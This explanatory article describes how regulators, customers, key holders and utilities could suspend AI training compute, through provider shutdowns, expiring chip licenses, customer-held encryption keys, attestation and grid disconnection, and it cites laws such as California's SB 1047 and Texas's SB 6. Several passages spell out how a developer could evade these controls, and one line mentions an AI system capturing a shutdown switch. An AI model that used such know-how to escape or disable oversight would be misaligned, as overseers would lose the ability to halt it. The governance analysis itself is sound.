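# How an outside party could suspend access to AI training compute

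## What suspending training compute from outside involves

A company trains a large AI model by running text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The capacity of those chips is called compute. Suspending training compute means stopping the chips in a way that someone can later undo, and keeping the partly trained model so that training can resume. The company that operates the chips can do this at any time. It is harder to give an outside party the same power, or to make the chips run only while certain conditions hold.

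Interest in such arrangements comes mostly from AI policy. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes compute an unusually good place to intervene, because a government can detect it, count it and keep people away from it, and only a few firms make the chips. They also called enforcement through the chips themselves highly speculative.

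### Who is outside

The developer trains the model. The compute provider operates the chips and rents or allocates them. The chip maker designs the hardware and its built-in software, and so decides what a chip can check before it does work. An outside party is anyone other than the provider who can stop the chips or attach conditions to their use, such as the customer, a government, or a neutral holder of keys.

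Companies often fill several of these roles. Most frontier (leading-edge) developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google is a developer, a provider and a customer. It divides its compute between its own models and outside cloud customers, and it rents about 110,000 more chips from SpaceX, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*.

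Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, so Anthropic has reason to care what SpaceX can do to its access. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the deal to SpaceX's failure to get the Colossus 1 site to work well with its other data centers. The contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing. After initial terms that end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' written notice, according to a Russian-language news report, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026).

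"Outside the provider" covers two opposite cases. In one, a customer worries that its provider might copy its weights or data, and wants to be able to make both useless to the provider. In the other, an authority restrains a customer that would much rather continue. Sastry and colleagues describe both. Cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not stealing from them, while a regulator might make large-scale access depend on, for example, the results of an audit. Because providers earn money by granting access, Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators decide who gets it and providers carry out the decision.

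A mechanism that works in one case can be useless in the other. An encryption key held by the customer lets it halt its own run, but doesn't help a regulator that wants to restrain that customer. A provider that obeys government orders restrains the customer, but doesn't help a customer who distrusts the provider. If the developer is its own provider, a switch operated by the provider's staff is still under the developer's control.

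### What a large training run looks like

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes one site in detail. The site has 83,000 Nvidia GB200 graphics processing units (GPUs) spread over five buildings that draw about 150 megawatts. A fast back-end network carries traffic between the GPUs, and a separate, slower front-end network handles general connections. Storage systems and ordinary servers hold and prepare the data. Electricity comes from the grid to main switchboards, then through smaller switchboards and panels to the racks.

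During training, the chips work in step. Each chip computes how the weights should change based on its own portion of the data, then the chips pool their results, update the weights and start again. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of the power swings this causes, puts each cycle at a few seconds, with tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs in lockstep. Every step waits for the slowest chip, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of such runs, reports that a single broken GPU can halt the whole job.

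Since training runs last weeks or months and hardware fails often, developers save checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the optimizer state, the training algorithm's running record of its recent adjustments. After a failure, the chips load the latest checkpoint and redo the work that came after it. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) aims to shorten this recovery. Stopping and resuming a run is therefore routine, though each stop loses some work.

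Because training chips work in lockstep, an outside party can stall all of them by stopping a modest number. The stall lasts only until the operator swaps in spares or restarts the job on fewer chips, so a determined operator can work around a partial stop. But an accidental partial stop still idles tens of thousands of healthy chips in the meantime.

### Where someone can interrupt it

A training run depends on several things at once, and removing any one of them stops it sooner or later:

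- The provider can suspend the customer's account, or make the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips) stop allotting chips to the run.
- Whoever holds the encryption keys to the training data and checkpoints can withhold them, so that the chips have nothing readable to load the next time they need it.
- The chip maker can build in a check that stops or slows the chip unless it has a valid permission.
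- The site operator can cut the back-end network, which ends joint training at once, or the front-end network, which isolates the site but may leave the chips computing for a while.
- A utility or the site operator can cut the electricity, although on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events in which they lost the grid, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note.

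Different people control each of these levels. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, and stresses that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. It also distinguishes narrow actions, such as disconnecting one chip, from blunt ones, such as disconnecting a data center.

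Suspension implies that the work survives, but not all five preserve it. An order to the scheduler can allow the run to save a final checkpoint before it ends, whereas a sudden loss of power erases all progress since the previous checkpoint.

### Stopping training is not withdrawing a model

Most public talk of an AI "kill switch" concerns finished models. After training a model, a developer runs copies of it to answer users, which is called inference or serving. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines an inference-time off-switch by four steps for cutting users off: slowing their access, suspending one customer, retiring a version of the model, or closing the whole service. In June 2026 the US government switched off an Anthropic model in three days. Hogg (2026) treated this as a new investment risk in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*. The bills before Congress have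 a similar target. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

Suspending a training run doesn't affect users of existing models, and the run's latest checkpoint stays in storage. Conversely, a developer can withdraw a model from every user and continue training its successor. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. They add that controls on training become much less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous system. Serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than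 those that could train one. This is the main reason to think that an outside switch is more likely to work against training than against inference. However, many clusters can do both, and a switch in the chips or the power supply stops whatever is running.

### Stop signals and expiring permissions

An outside party can halt a chip by telling it to stop, or by ceasing to tell it that it may continue.

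A stop signal works only if it reaches the chip. The sender has to know where the chip is, have a working channel to it, and count on the people and software along the way to pass the signal on. Someone who wants to keep training can block the signal by disconnecting the cable. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) avoids stop signals altogether because, he says, nobody can reliably send one to chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet.

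With an expiring permission the chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it works. In Petrie's design the allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid license arrives, falls by one with each authorised operation, and halts essential circuits when it returns to zero. To stop the chip the authority does nothing. Cutting the cable then only hurts the person who cuts it, because the next license cannot get in. (An offline license applies the same idea to chips without a permanent network link.)

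Licenses that let a chip keep working through a network failure also delay a suspension. Suppose that each license tops the chip up to seven days of work and that the authority renews it daily. The chip then always has between six and seven days of work left, so training can continue for that long whether the network fails or the authority decides to stop the run. Shorter licenses reduce the authority's delay, but they also reduce the length of network failure that training can survive. An authority that needs to stop a run within the hour has to have a stop signal as well, or issue very short licenses and accept that even short network failures will interrupt training.

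A fail-closed arrangement stops computing when nobody can reach it, and a fail-open one lets computing continue. Petrie's chips fail closed. A plain stop signal fails open, since a message that never arrives changes nothing. A designer can choose how the system fails separately from the mechanism used to stop computing. A regulator could instruct a provider's staff to halt a run unless they hear from it by noon each day, which fails closed without any special hardware. A chip with expiring licenses could accept automatic renewals from a local server whenever the distant issuer is unreachable, which fails open.

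If the system fails closed, training stops whenever the link to the outside party is lost. A broken server then stops training when no one ordered it, and a rival or a hostile state can halt a run by attacking the link. If the system fails open, training continues without the link, so the developer can avoid a suspension by attacking it.

### The cryptography, in one example

Most outside switches rely on a few tools from cryptography. An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble and unscramble data. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it, but cannot use that key to produce new signatures. A nonce is a number used only once, which prevents anyone from passing off an old message as new. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant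 device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about its hardware and the software it is running.

Suppose that a developer rents a chip at a provider's site and that a public authority must approve each day's work.

1. The developer encrypts its checkpoint before storing it at the site, and keeps the encryption key in an HSM on its own premises.
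2. On Monday the developer sends the chip the nonce 5520. The chip returns an attestation that contains 5520, so it cannot be last week's, and names the chip model and the software it is running. The developer finds what it expected and sends the key over a protected connection. The chip decrypts the checkpoint and loads it.
3. The chip generates a nonce of its own, 4817, and sends it to the authority. The authority's HSM signs a license that reads "4817, one day's work". The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the chip maker wired in at the factory, and raises its allowance.
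4. On Tuesday the authority declines to sign. The provider tries Monday's license again, but the chip's nonce is now 9026 and the old license does not match. The allowance runs out and the chip halts.

Real nonces are much longer. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licenses, a new 128-bit nonce would have about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one.

Each party in the example has a different power. The authority can stop the work without seeing the checkpoint. The developer can withhold its key the next time the chip has to load something, but the chip already has Monday's weights in memory and can keep using them without the key. The provider can shut off the chip but cannot extend the license. It also cannot read the weights if the chip runs them in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the hardware's owner (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level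 Governance of AI Compute*). Attestation provides evidence about what a chip is running, but does not establish whether anyone should be running it.

The licensing scheme depends on the authority's private key. A thief who copies it can sign unlimited licenses, and if every copy is destroyed, the chips can never run again. Petrie's remedies include hardware security modules (HSMs), backups in several places, and a quorum rule that requires several key holders to sign together.

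### Five places to put the switch

People disagree over where to place the control that suspends training. Some would leave it with the provider, acting on orders, since Ansari rates a provider's control over customer access as deployable today. Others would use encryption keys held outside the provider, so that a run depends on someone the provider does not control. A third group would build the control into the chip, which would reach customers who own their hardware or move to a lenient country, but Ansari says this still needs research and development.

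Others would divide control of the switch among several parties. Sastry and colleagues discuss digital votes and vetoes over large training runs, modelled partly on the locks that require several people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Ansari found no prototype and calls the idea speculative. The last view is that no switch should exist outside the companies, because whoever captured it, whether a government, a criminal or an AI system, could disable computing that many people rely on. Sastry and colleagues take that danger seriously, even though they set out the case for such controls. Proposals for where to put a switch can also be combined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that joins limits inside the chip to offline licensing and regulatory permits.

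Approaches to suspending compute differ on four points: whether an attacker could take control of the shutoff mechanism or a developer could evade it, whether it can suspend months-long training runs without ruining them, who has the legal authority to use it, and what rights the people it cuts off have.

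## The provider or site operator stops the chips when ordered

In the simplest arrangement, a government orders the compute provider to stop a customer's training run, and the provider's staff stop it with the tools they already use to manage the cluster. Nobody has to design a new chip or hand encryption keys to a third party.

Providers already cut off customers who break their terms of service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated this as "highly feasible" because a provider controls the hardware physically and through its management software. In April 2026, Ansari rated the same measure as deployable today but relied on that paper, so the two ratings are not independent evidence.

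A regulator would also have few companies to deal with, because five firms own most of the world's AI compute. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding when the law requires it, and to banks, which verify their customers and block illicit payments.

Renting chips also gives a government more control than selling them does. Once a chip maker has exported a chip, it cannot change how the buyer uses it. A provider that sells computing power by the hour or month can withdraw it at any point, as Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce. The provider can also restrict a customer without cutting them off, for example by capping the customer's chip use while an investigation continues.

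### Knowing which customer to stop

An order to cut off a company is of little use unless the provider knows which accounts are the company's. Heim and Egan proposed a "know your customer" rule like the one for banks. Providers would verify the identity of any customer who used more than a set amount of compute, watch for fraud and evasion, and restrict customers who posed a national security risk. They supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for one model, which was more than any model had used at the time.

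They also advised against barring whole countries from large-scale rented compute at that stage. A ban would push customers towards providers in less regulated places, where the US could not monitor them or shut them off. They preferred to block companies on the US government's list of restricted entities and keep a wider shutoff in reserve.

The US had started to build such a system. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers. A new executive order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

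Ansari rates customer identification as near-term rather than ready. A single provider can do it with existing technology, but a customer that one provider turns away can divide its work among several others (discussed in the section on evasion). Heim and Egan suggested that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which names appear on both. Providers could then spot a customer that stays just under the threshold at each one.

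### One suspension, step by step

Suppose a regulator has the legal power to suspend a training run and uses it against a developer that rents 30,000 chips from a provider. The regulator wants the work preserved so that training can resume if the developer fixes the problem.

1. The provider receives the order and checks that it is genuine. The regulator signs the order with its private key. The provider's legal staff verify the signature and phone an official whose number they already have. Without these checks, anyone who could forge an order could cause a false stop. With them, a genuine order that arrives on a Saturday night may wait until someone with the authority to act reads it.

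2. The provider's staff find the accounts and the jobs. Billing records show which machines the customer holds, and network records show which of them can communicate and so might be working on the same job. A developer that rents through a subsidiary or a reseller may not appear under its own name. The staff may also pick the wrong job, because they normally see how hard the chips are working but not which model they are training. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power, network and chip activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

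3. The provider asks the developer to save a checkpoint. The developer's own training software usually has to do this. The developer may stall, either to gain training time or to copy the weights somewhere else. The provider therefore sets a limit of, say, 15 minutes and then stops the run regardless. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour anyway, a developer that refuses to cooperate loses at most an hour of work.

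4. The provider's engineers drain the scheduler, which means that they let it start no new jobs for the customer and end the current ones. Training software that recovers automatically from hardware failures may treat the stop as one more failure and restart the run on other machines, so the engineers have to block the whole account. A developer that rents entire machines may run its own scheduler on them. The provider then can't drain it and has to go straight to withdrawing the machines.

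5. The provider withdraws the allocation by cancelling the customer's access and taking back the machines. Part of the run survives if the staff overlook an account in another region. A different problem arises if the provider rents the chips to someone else. The developer might then wait months for similar capacity, and the suspension becomes a cancellation in practice. The order needs to state whether the provider must hold the chips in reserve, and the contract needs to settle who pays for them.

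6. The provider's storage staff freeze the checkpoints, so that nobody can delete them or copy them out. They can do this without being able to read them. The freeze is too late if the developer already has a copy at another site, although providers meter the data that leaves a cluster, so their records may reveal a large transfer. A cautious regulator would have the provider block large outgoing transfers before it asks for the checkpoint. The staff also have to switch off any routine clean-up of inactive accounts, which could delete the files they mean to keep.

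7. The provider confirms that it has complied, and the regulator checks. The provider sends its logs. Working chips draw considerably more power than idle ones, so the regulator can compare the logs with the electricity meter, or send an inspector to the site. The meter will show little change if another customer is already using the chips. Confirmation from this provider also gives no assurance that the developer hasn't resumed the run from a copy elsewhere.

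Most of the possible failures here are organisational. A regulator and a provider could make them much less likely by agreeing on contacts, formats and time limits in advance, then rehearsing a shutdown on a small job.

A provider can stop a company's account much more easily than it can stop a particular model. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not enforce an order against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers promise not to do this unless the law compels them or they need to maintain the cluster. A regulator that wants to halt one run and leave the developer's other work alone therefore needs either the developer to identify the run truthfully or a legal power to make the provider look.

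### California's draft duty on cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is probably the most detailed attempt to write this arrangement into law. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it that year.

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and were joined by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second. The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". For a newly trained model, that initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. The operator would have needed written policies and procedures to:

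- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with the date and time of each access;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
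- have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources in use to train or operate models under the customer's control.

The last duty is to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The clause does not specify who may order a shutdown or how quickly "promptly" is, and it does not require anyone to save the customer's work. An operator could have complied with a control that cut the customer off without warning. The clause also covers operating models as well as training them, so a full shutdown could have taken down the developer's public products along with the training run. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but its section on cluster operators contains no such requirement.

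The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but only over a violation of the bill. The fines for operators were small, and alone would have done little to deter a provider with a valuable customer. A first violation carried a fine of at most $50,000, less than 0.05% of the compute cost of any newly trained model that the bill covered. Later violations carried up to $100,000 each, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

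### When the provider is also the developer

The procedure above relies on a provider that is willing to stop a customer's training run. If a company trains its own model on its own chips, the order goes to the party it is meant to restrain. The engineers who would carry out the shutdown report to executives who want the run to finish. Such a company could spend days disputing whether the order is valid, or move the run to an internal project with a different name.

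Concentrated ownership of AI compute makes it attractive to rely on providers, but it also worsens conflicts of interest. The five largest owners include developers such as Google and Meta, which would have an incentive to resist an order to stop their own chips. A provider that competes with its customer has an incentive to comply too readily. SpaceX, for instance, would lose less than a neutral provider by obeying a doubtful order against Anthropic.

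Heim and colleagues reply that the law should apply to whoever owns and operates the data center, whether or not there is an outside customer, so that a company can't escape its duties by classing its training as internal use. The California Legislature took a similar approach. Its bill would have required a developer to have its own capability for a full shutdown, state in writing when it would use it, make senior staff responsible for compliance and, from 2026, undergo a yearly outside audit. The developer's fines would also have been much larger, at up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation. They would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

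This closes the legal gap, but whether it closes the practical one depends on why the authority wants to stop the run. Companies obey many orders they dislike because a government can detect and punish disobedience. A site that draws 150 megawatts is hard to hide, and an inspector can visit it. A few days of delay do little damage if the regulator's complaint is that a developer skipped an audit. But if the regulator fears that the next few days of training are themselves dangerous, a later fine is a poor substitute for a switch controlled by someone other than the operator.

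Ansari thinks the main limit on control through providers is that a developer can move its work abroad, and no version of the reply helps with that.

### Cutting the electricity

An electric utility is usually a separate company from both the developer and the provider, and it can disconnect a site without knowing anything about the computing inside. Texas has prepared for such disconnections, for reasons unrelated to AI safety, through *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law covering large users of electricity on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of households without power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

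The main provision concerns firm load shed, in which utilities cut off customers because the grid is short of power. For any site that connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, the utility must have a protocol for curtailing the site's demand during firm load shed. Any equipment this requires has to be in place before the site connects. The law exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. (Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 megawatts for this duty, but the section itself contains none.)

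A different rule applies to new or expanded sites whose own generators can supply at least half their demand. It covers sites above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if the state's utility commission sets one. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require such a site either to cut its demand or to run its generators. ERCOT must also set up a service that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

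Texas shows that a government can require shutoff equipment as a condition of connecting to the grid. These powers cover only electricity shortages, so a government that wanted to stop a training run would need a different legal basis. The rule on generators also would not stop the chips, because a data center can comply by switching to its own power and continuing to compute.

Disconnecting a very large site also affects everyone else on the grid. At first, power stations keep producing as much electricity as before, so the frequency of the alternating current rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and nearby states, warns that such spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances.

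PJM's largest case so far came on July 22, 2026, when a power line failed in Northern Virginia and data centers in the area switched themselves to backup power. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant harm to reliability.

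About 1,500 megawatts of load dropped off the same grid in July 2024. In *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level. Operators still had to lower the voltage, and NERC expects the risk to increase as data centers grow. NERC counted two losses of load of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025, according to Power Magazine.

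On this evidence, a large grid could absorb the loss of one site drawing a few hundred megawatts, with some inconvenience to its operators. The 150-megawatt Meta cluster described earlier draws about 4% of what PJM lost in July 2026. The same loss matters more on a grid that is small or already under strain, and an order to halt every large site in Northern Virginia at once could cause a larger loss than PJM has ever handled. A government planning such a step would need to warn the grid operator and stagger the disconnections. It would also need to reconnect the sites gradually, since NERC warns that reconnecting large sites too quickly causes problems too.

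If the operator stops the jobs through the scheduler, the site's power demand still drops when the chips go idle. The operator may need batteries or dummy calculations to lower it gradually.

Backup power is the greater obstacle to stopping the chips by cutting grid power. According to NERC, batteries take over as soon as the grid supply falters and carry the load until diesel generators start. In July 2024, most of the data centers that disconnected from the grid ran on their own supply for hours. To stop the chips, someone on site must also shut down the batteries and generators. If the developer owns the site, that person works for the developer. After a utility disconnects a developer that refuses to stop, training may continue for as long as the generators can carry the load and have fuel.

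## Encryption keys held by the customer or a third party

A key holder outside the provider can refuse to let anyone decrypt a training run's data and checkpoints, whereas an order to stop the chips works only if someone at the site carries it out.

Cloud companies already sell encryption that uses keys held by the customer or a third party. They designed it to protect customers' data, though, and it is a slow and incomplete way to suspend a training run.

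### Why customers and governments want their own keys

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that customers and regulators want control over where their data is and which of the provider's staff can reach it. They also want operational independence, so that their services survive a disruption, but an encryption key helps only with control over data.

A developer has most reason to worry about its model's weights, especially if the provider is a competitor, as SpaceX is for Anthropic. The cloud provider AWS says nobody at the company has any mechanism for reaching customer data on its current servers, and the security firm NCC Group has validated the design. A customer that believes this may still want a key, because a key gives it a control it can use by itself.

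*Customer-Managed Keys for AWS KMS on Crusoe Cloud* (Kannan, Jensen and Liang, 2026) says a customer might use its key to cut off access after a suspected breach, when it leaves a supplier, or when it has to lock data for a legal dispute. All three writers work for Crusoe, which rents out AI chips. The customer doesn't have to wait for the provider's support staff, and each use of the key is recorded in the customer's own logs.

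A government that rents foreign chips for a national AI project has the same reasons to hold its own encryption keys. It may also fear that the foreign provider will cut off its access, but holding the keys would not prevent that.

### How envelope encryption works

A checkpoint is too large to send to a distant key holder every time someone saves or loads it. Storage systems therefore use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key, held elsewhere, encrypts the first key.

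1. When the run saves a checkpoint, the provider's storage system obtains a new random key, called the data key.
2. The storage system encrypts the checkpoint with the data key. This happens on the provider's own machines, so it is fast.
3. The key service that holds the outside key encrypts the data key. Engineers call this wrapping.
4. The storage system keeps the wrapped data key next to the encrypted checkpoint and, once it has finished writing, erases the unwrapped copy.
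5. To load the checkpoint later, the storage system sends the wrapped data key to the key service. If the service agrees, it unwraps the data key and returns it, and the storage system decrypts the checkpoint.

The outside key encrypts the data keys, which in turn encrypt the checkpoint. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* states that customers' keys encrypt the data keys and "not the data itself". The key holder therefore handles very little data per request and never sees the model.

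The provider's machines hold the unwrapped data key while they work. A key holder who withdraws the outside key blocks step 5 from then on, but can't take back data keys that the service has already unwrapped. Replacing the outside key doesn't invalidate those data keys either. When a customer switches a disk to a different outside key, Google Cloud wraps the same data key again, so anyone who had copied that data key could still read the disk.

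### Where the outside key is kept

The simplest option is a customer-managed key in the provider's own key service. The customer decides who may use the key and can disable it at any time. Microsoft says customers of its Azure cloud can generate the key in Microsoft's key store or import one. The customer still relies on the provider's equipment to keep the key safe and to block its use when the customer says to.

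A customer that wants more separation from its cloud provider can keep the key in an external system. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes keys that stay in a key manager outside Google Cloud. Crusoe's customers keep theirs in an AWS account, so a customer that distrusts Crusoe has to trust Amazon with the key. Crusoe gets permission to use the key but never possesses it.

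The strictest option is a key that never leaves the customer's own hardware security module (HSM), so no cloud company ever has it. The provider sends a wrapped data key to the HSM, which unwraps it and returns the data key. The training run then depends on the customer's HSM and its network link, and losing the key would make the data permanently unreadable (see the section on attacks).

Google has also let customers supply the encryption key itself for disks and disk images. It ended new use of this option on July 20, 2026 and will remove it a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine*. Google recommends switching to keys in its own key service.

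Even with the strictest external-key option, the unwrapped data key ends up on the provider's machine. Google Cloud therefore overstates customers' control over data already in use when it says that external keys, combined with a stated reason for each request, make customers the "ultimate arbiter" of access to their data. Keeping the external key in the customer's hardware security module (HSM) makes a refusal more dependable, but the refusal takes just as long to affect a running job.

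### What happens to a running job

If the key holder disables the key in the middle of a training run, the key service starts refusing requests almost at once, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. However, AWS's hardware keeps the unwrapped data key for an encrypted disk as long as the disk stays attached to a running machine, so the job can keep reading and writing for weeks. The refusal takes effect only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

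Withdrawing the key has even less effect on the weights, because they are already in the chips' memory. When Google Cloud announced the feature, it described the external key as controlling the moment when data passes from "at-rest to in-use", and a run in progress is already past that point.

If the key is withheld, a training run stops when it needs something it can't decrypt, such as the next batch of training data or, after a hardware failure, its latest checkpoint. On a large cluster, the next failure may be only hours away. But some training software keeps copies of recent checkpoints in the memory of other machines and can recover from those without the key.

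Some providers also shut machines down after a customer revokes a key. Customers who fine-tune models (train them further) on OpenAI's platform can also hold their own keys. OpenAI tells them to wait an hour for its stored copies to expire before testing a revocation.

| Provider | Effect of withdrawing the key | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Running machines continue; nobody can re-attach a disk | Until someone detaches the disk |
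| Google Cloud | Machines shut down, if the customer chose this option | Up to 7 hours |
| Microsoft | Disk reads and writes fail, and machines shut down automatically | Generally one hour before reads and writes start to fail |
| OpenAI | The customer can't use its earlier fine-tuned models or download earlier batch files | Up to one hour |
| Kannan and colleagues (Crusoe) | Crusoe can't decrypt the customer's data | "Immediate" |

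Crusoe's claim seems inconsistent with the others. Crusoe uses the same envelope method, so "immediate" probably describes new requests to use the key, not jobs that already hold a data key.

The customer decides whether to turn on the Google option when creating each machine, so a customer that expects a regulator to withdraw the key can leave the option off. On both Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the provider's software carries out the shutdown, so a key holder who distrusts the provider can't rely on it.

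Disabling a key is reversible. A Google Cloud customer that re-enables its key regains access to its disks, although it has to restart the machines itself. If it destroys the key, it loses the data on those disks permanently. An outside party that wants to suspend access should therefore be able to disable the key but not destroy it.

### Storage that the customer's key does not cover

Training jobs often copy data from central storage to fast disks inside each machine, and customers' keys often don't apply to those disks. According to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for encryption*, Microsoft's keys, not the customer's, encrypt the operating system disks of the machines that Azure customers use to fine-tune models. Microsoft's keys also encrypt the temporary disks on serverless machines (which Azure creates for a job and removes afterwards), although customers may store training data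 there. Google Cloud customers can't use their own keys for disks built into the machine.

Microsoft's *Configure customer-managed keys for Azure managed disks* lists similar exceptions for Databricks, a data-processing service that runs on Azure. Customers' keys protect its data disks, but not its operating system disks or its serverless machines.

These temporary disks last only as long as the job or the machine. The gap therefore lets a running job continue for longer, but doesn't let anyone restart it after the machines shut down.

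Settings can also leave data outside the key's control. A customer that sets its own key on an Azure AI project has to set it again on the storage the project uses, because Microsoft doesn't apply it there automatically. Google Cloud can't apply a customer's key to an existing disk. It also lets a customer copy a protected disk to a new one under Google's keys, as long as the original key still works. If a regulator held the key and the developer managed the disks, the developer could make such a copy before the regulator disabled the key.

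A developer can close most of these gaps by encrypting everything in its own software before writing it to disk. This works well against a provider that might try to read the data, but a regulator would then be relying on the developer's software.

### One withdrawal, minute by minute

The following example shows how the delays combine. It assumes that:

- a developer rents 30,000 chips, and an outside key protects its training data and checkpoints;
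- the provider's machines keep each unwrapped data key for one hour, and last renewed them all just before 12:00;
- the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, at a quarter past and a quarter to the hour, and each save is instant;
- the machines hold five minutes of training data in memory and have no other local copy;
- no hardware fails, and the provider doesn't shut anything down.

At 12:00 the key holder disables the key. The key service refuses new requests, but the chips continue as before.

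At 12:15 and 12:45 the run saves checkpoints as usual, because the machines still have the data keys.

At 13:00 the data keys expire. The machines can no longer read from storage or save to it.

At 13:05 the chips run out of training data, and progress ends.

The 12:45 checkpoint survives in encrypted form. The run loses the 20 minutes of work after it, or 10,000 chip-hours. If the key holder re-enables the key next week, the developer can resume from 12:45. Until then, nobody, including the developer, can load that checkpoint from storage.

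So the key holder waits 65 minutes for the run to stop, and the developer keeps 45 minutes of progress made after the withdrawal. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If each machine had a full copy of the training data on a local disk, the chips would continue past 13:05. The save at 13:15 would fail, which would crash some training programs, but a determined developer could have the run save its checkpoints elsewhere under another key. Under AWS's rule for attached disks, nothing would happen at 13:00. If only Google's shutdown option stopped the run, the chips could continue until 19:00.

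### Releasing keys only to attested machines

Envelope encryption also leaves a security gap. To compute on the data, the provider's machine needs both the data key and the readable data, and anyone who controls the machine's operating system could copy them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how confidential computing addresses this. The processor runs the job inside a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. On recent Nvidia systems the protection extends to the GPUs and the links between them. (Asad and Grunseid measured what this costs in speed and did not test whether the protection holds.)

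A key holder can then release data keys only to machines that show what they are running. Nvidia's documentation covers the basic step, in which a job verifies the hardware and its security settings before it releases secrets. A key service that used this for a training run might work as follows:

1. The job starts inside the trusted execution environment. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
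2. The software creates a temporary pair of keys and asks the key service for a nonce.
3. The processor and the GPUs sign reports on their state. Together the reports contain the fingerprint, the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the fingerprint is on its approved list. It also checks any other conditions for the run.
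5. The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only this job can open it. It sends the result with a time limit of, say, 15 minutes.
6. Before the time runs out, the software asks for another 15 minutes. If the key service refuses, the software saves a final checkpoint, erases the data key and the weights from memory, and stops.

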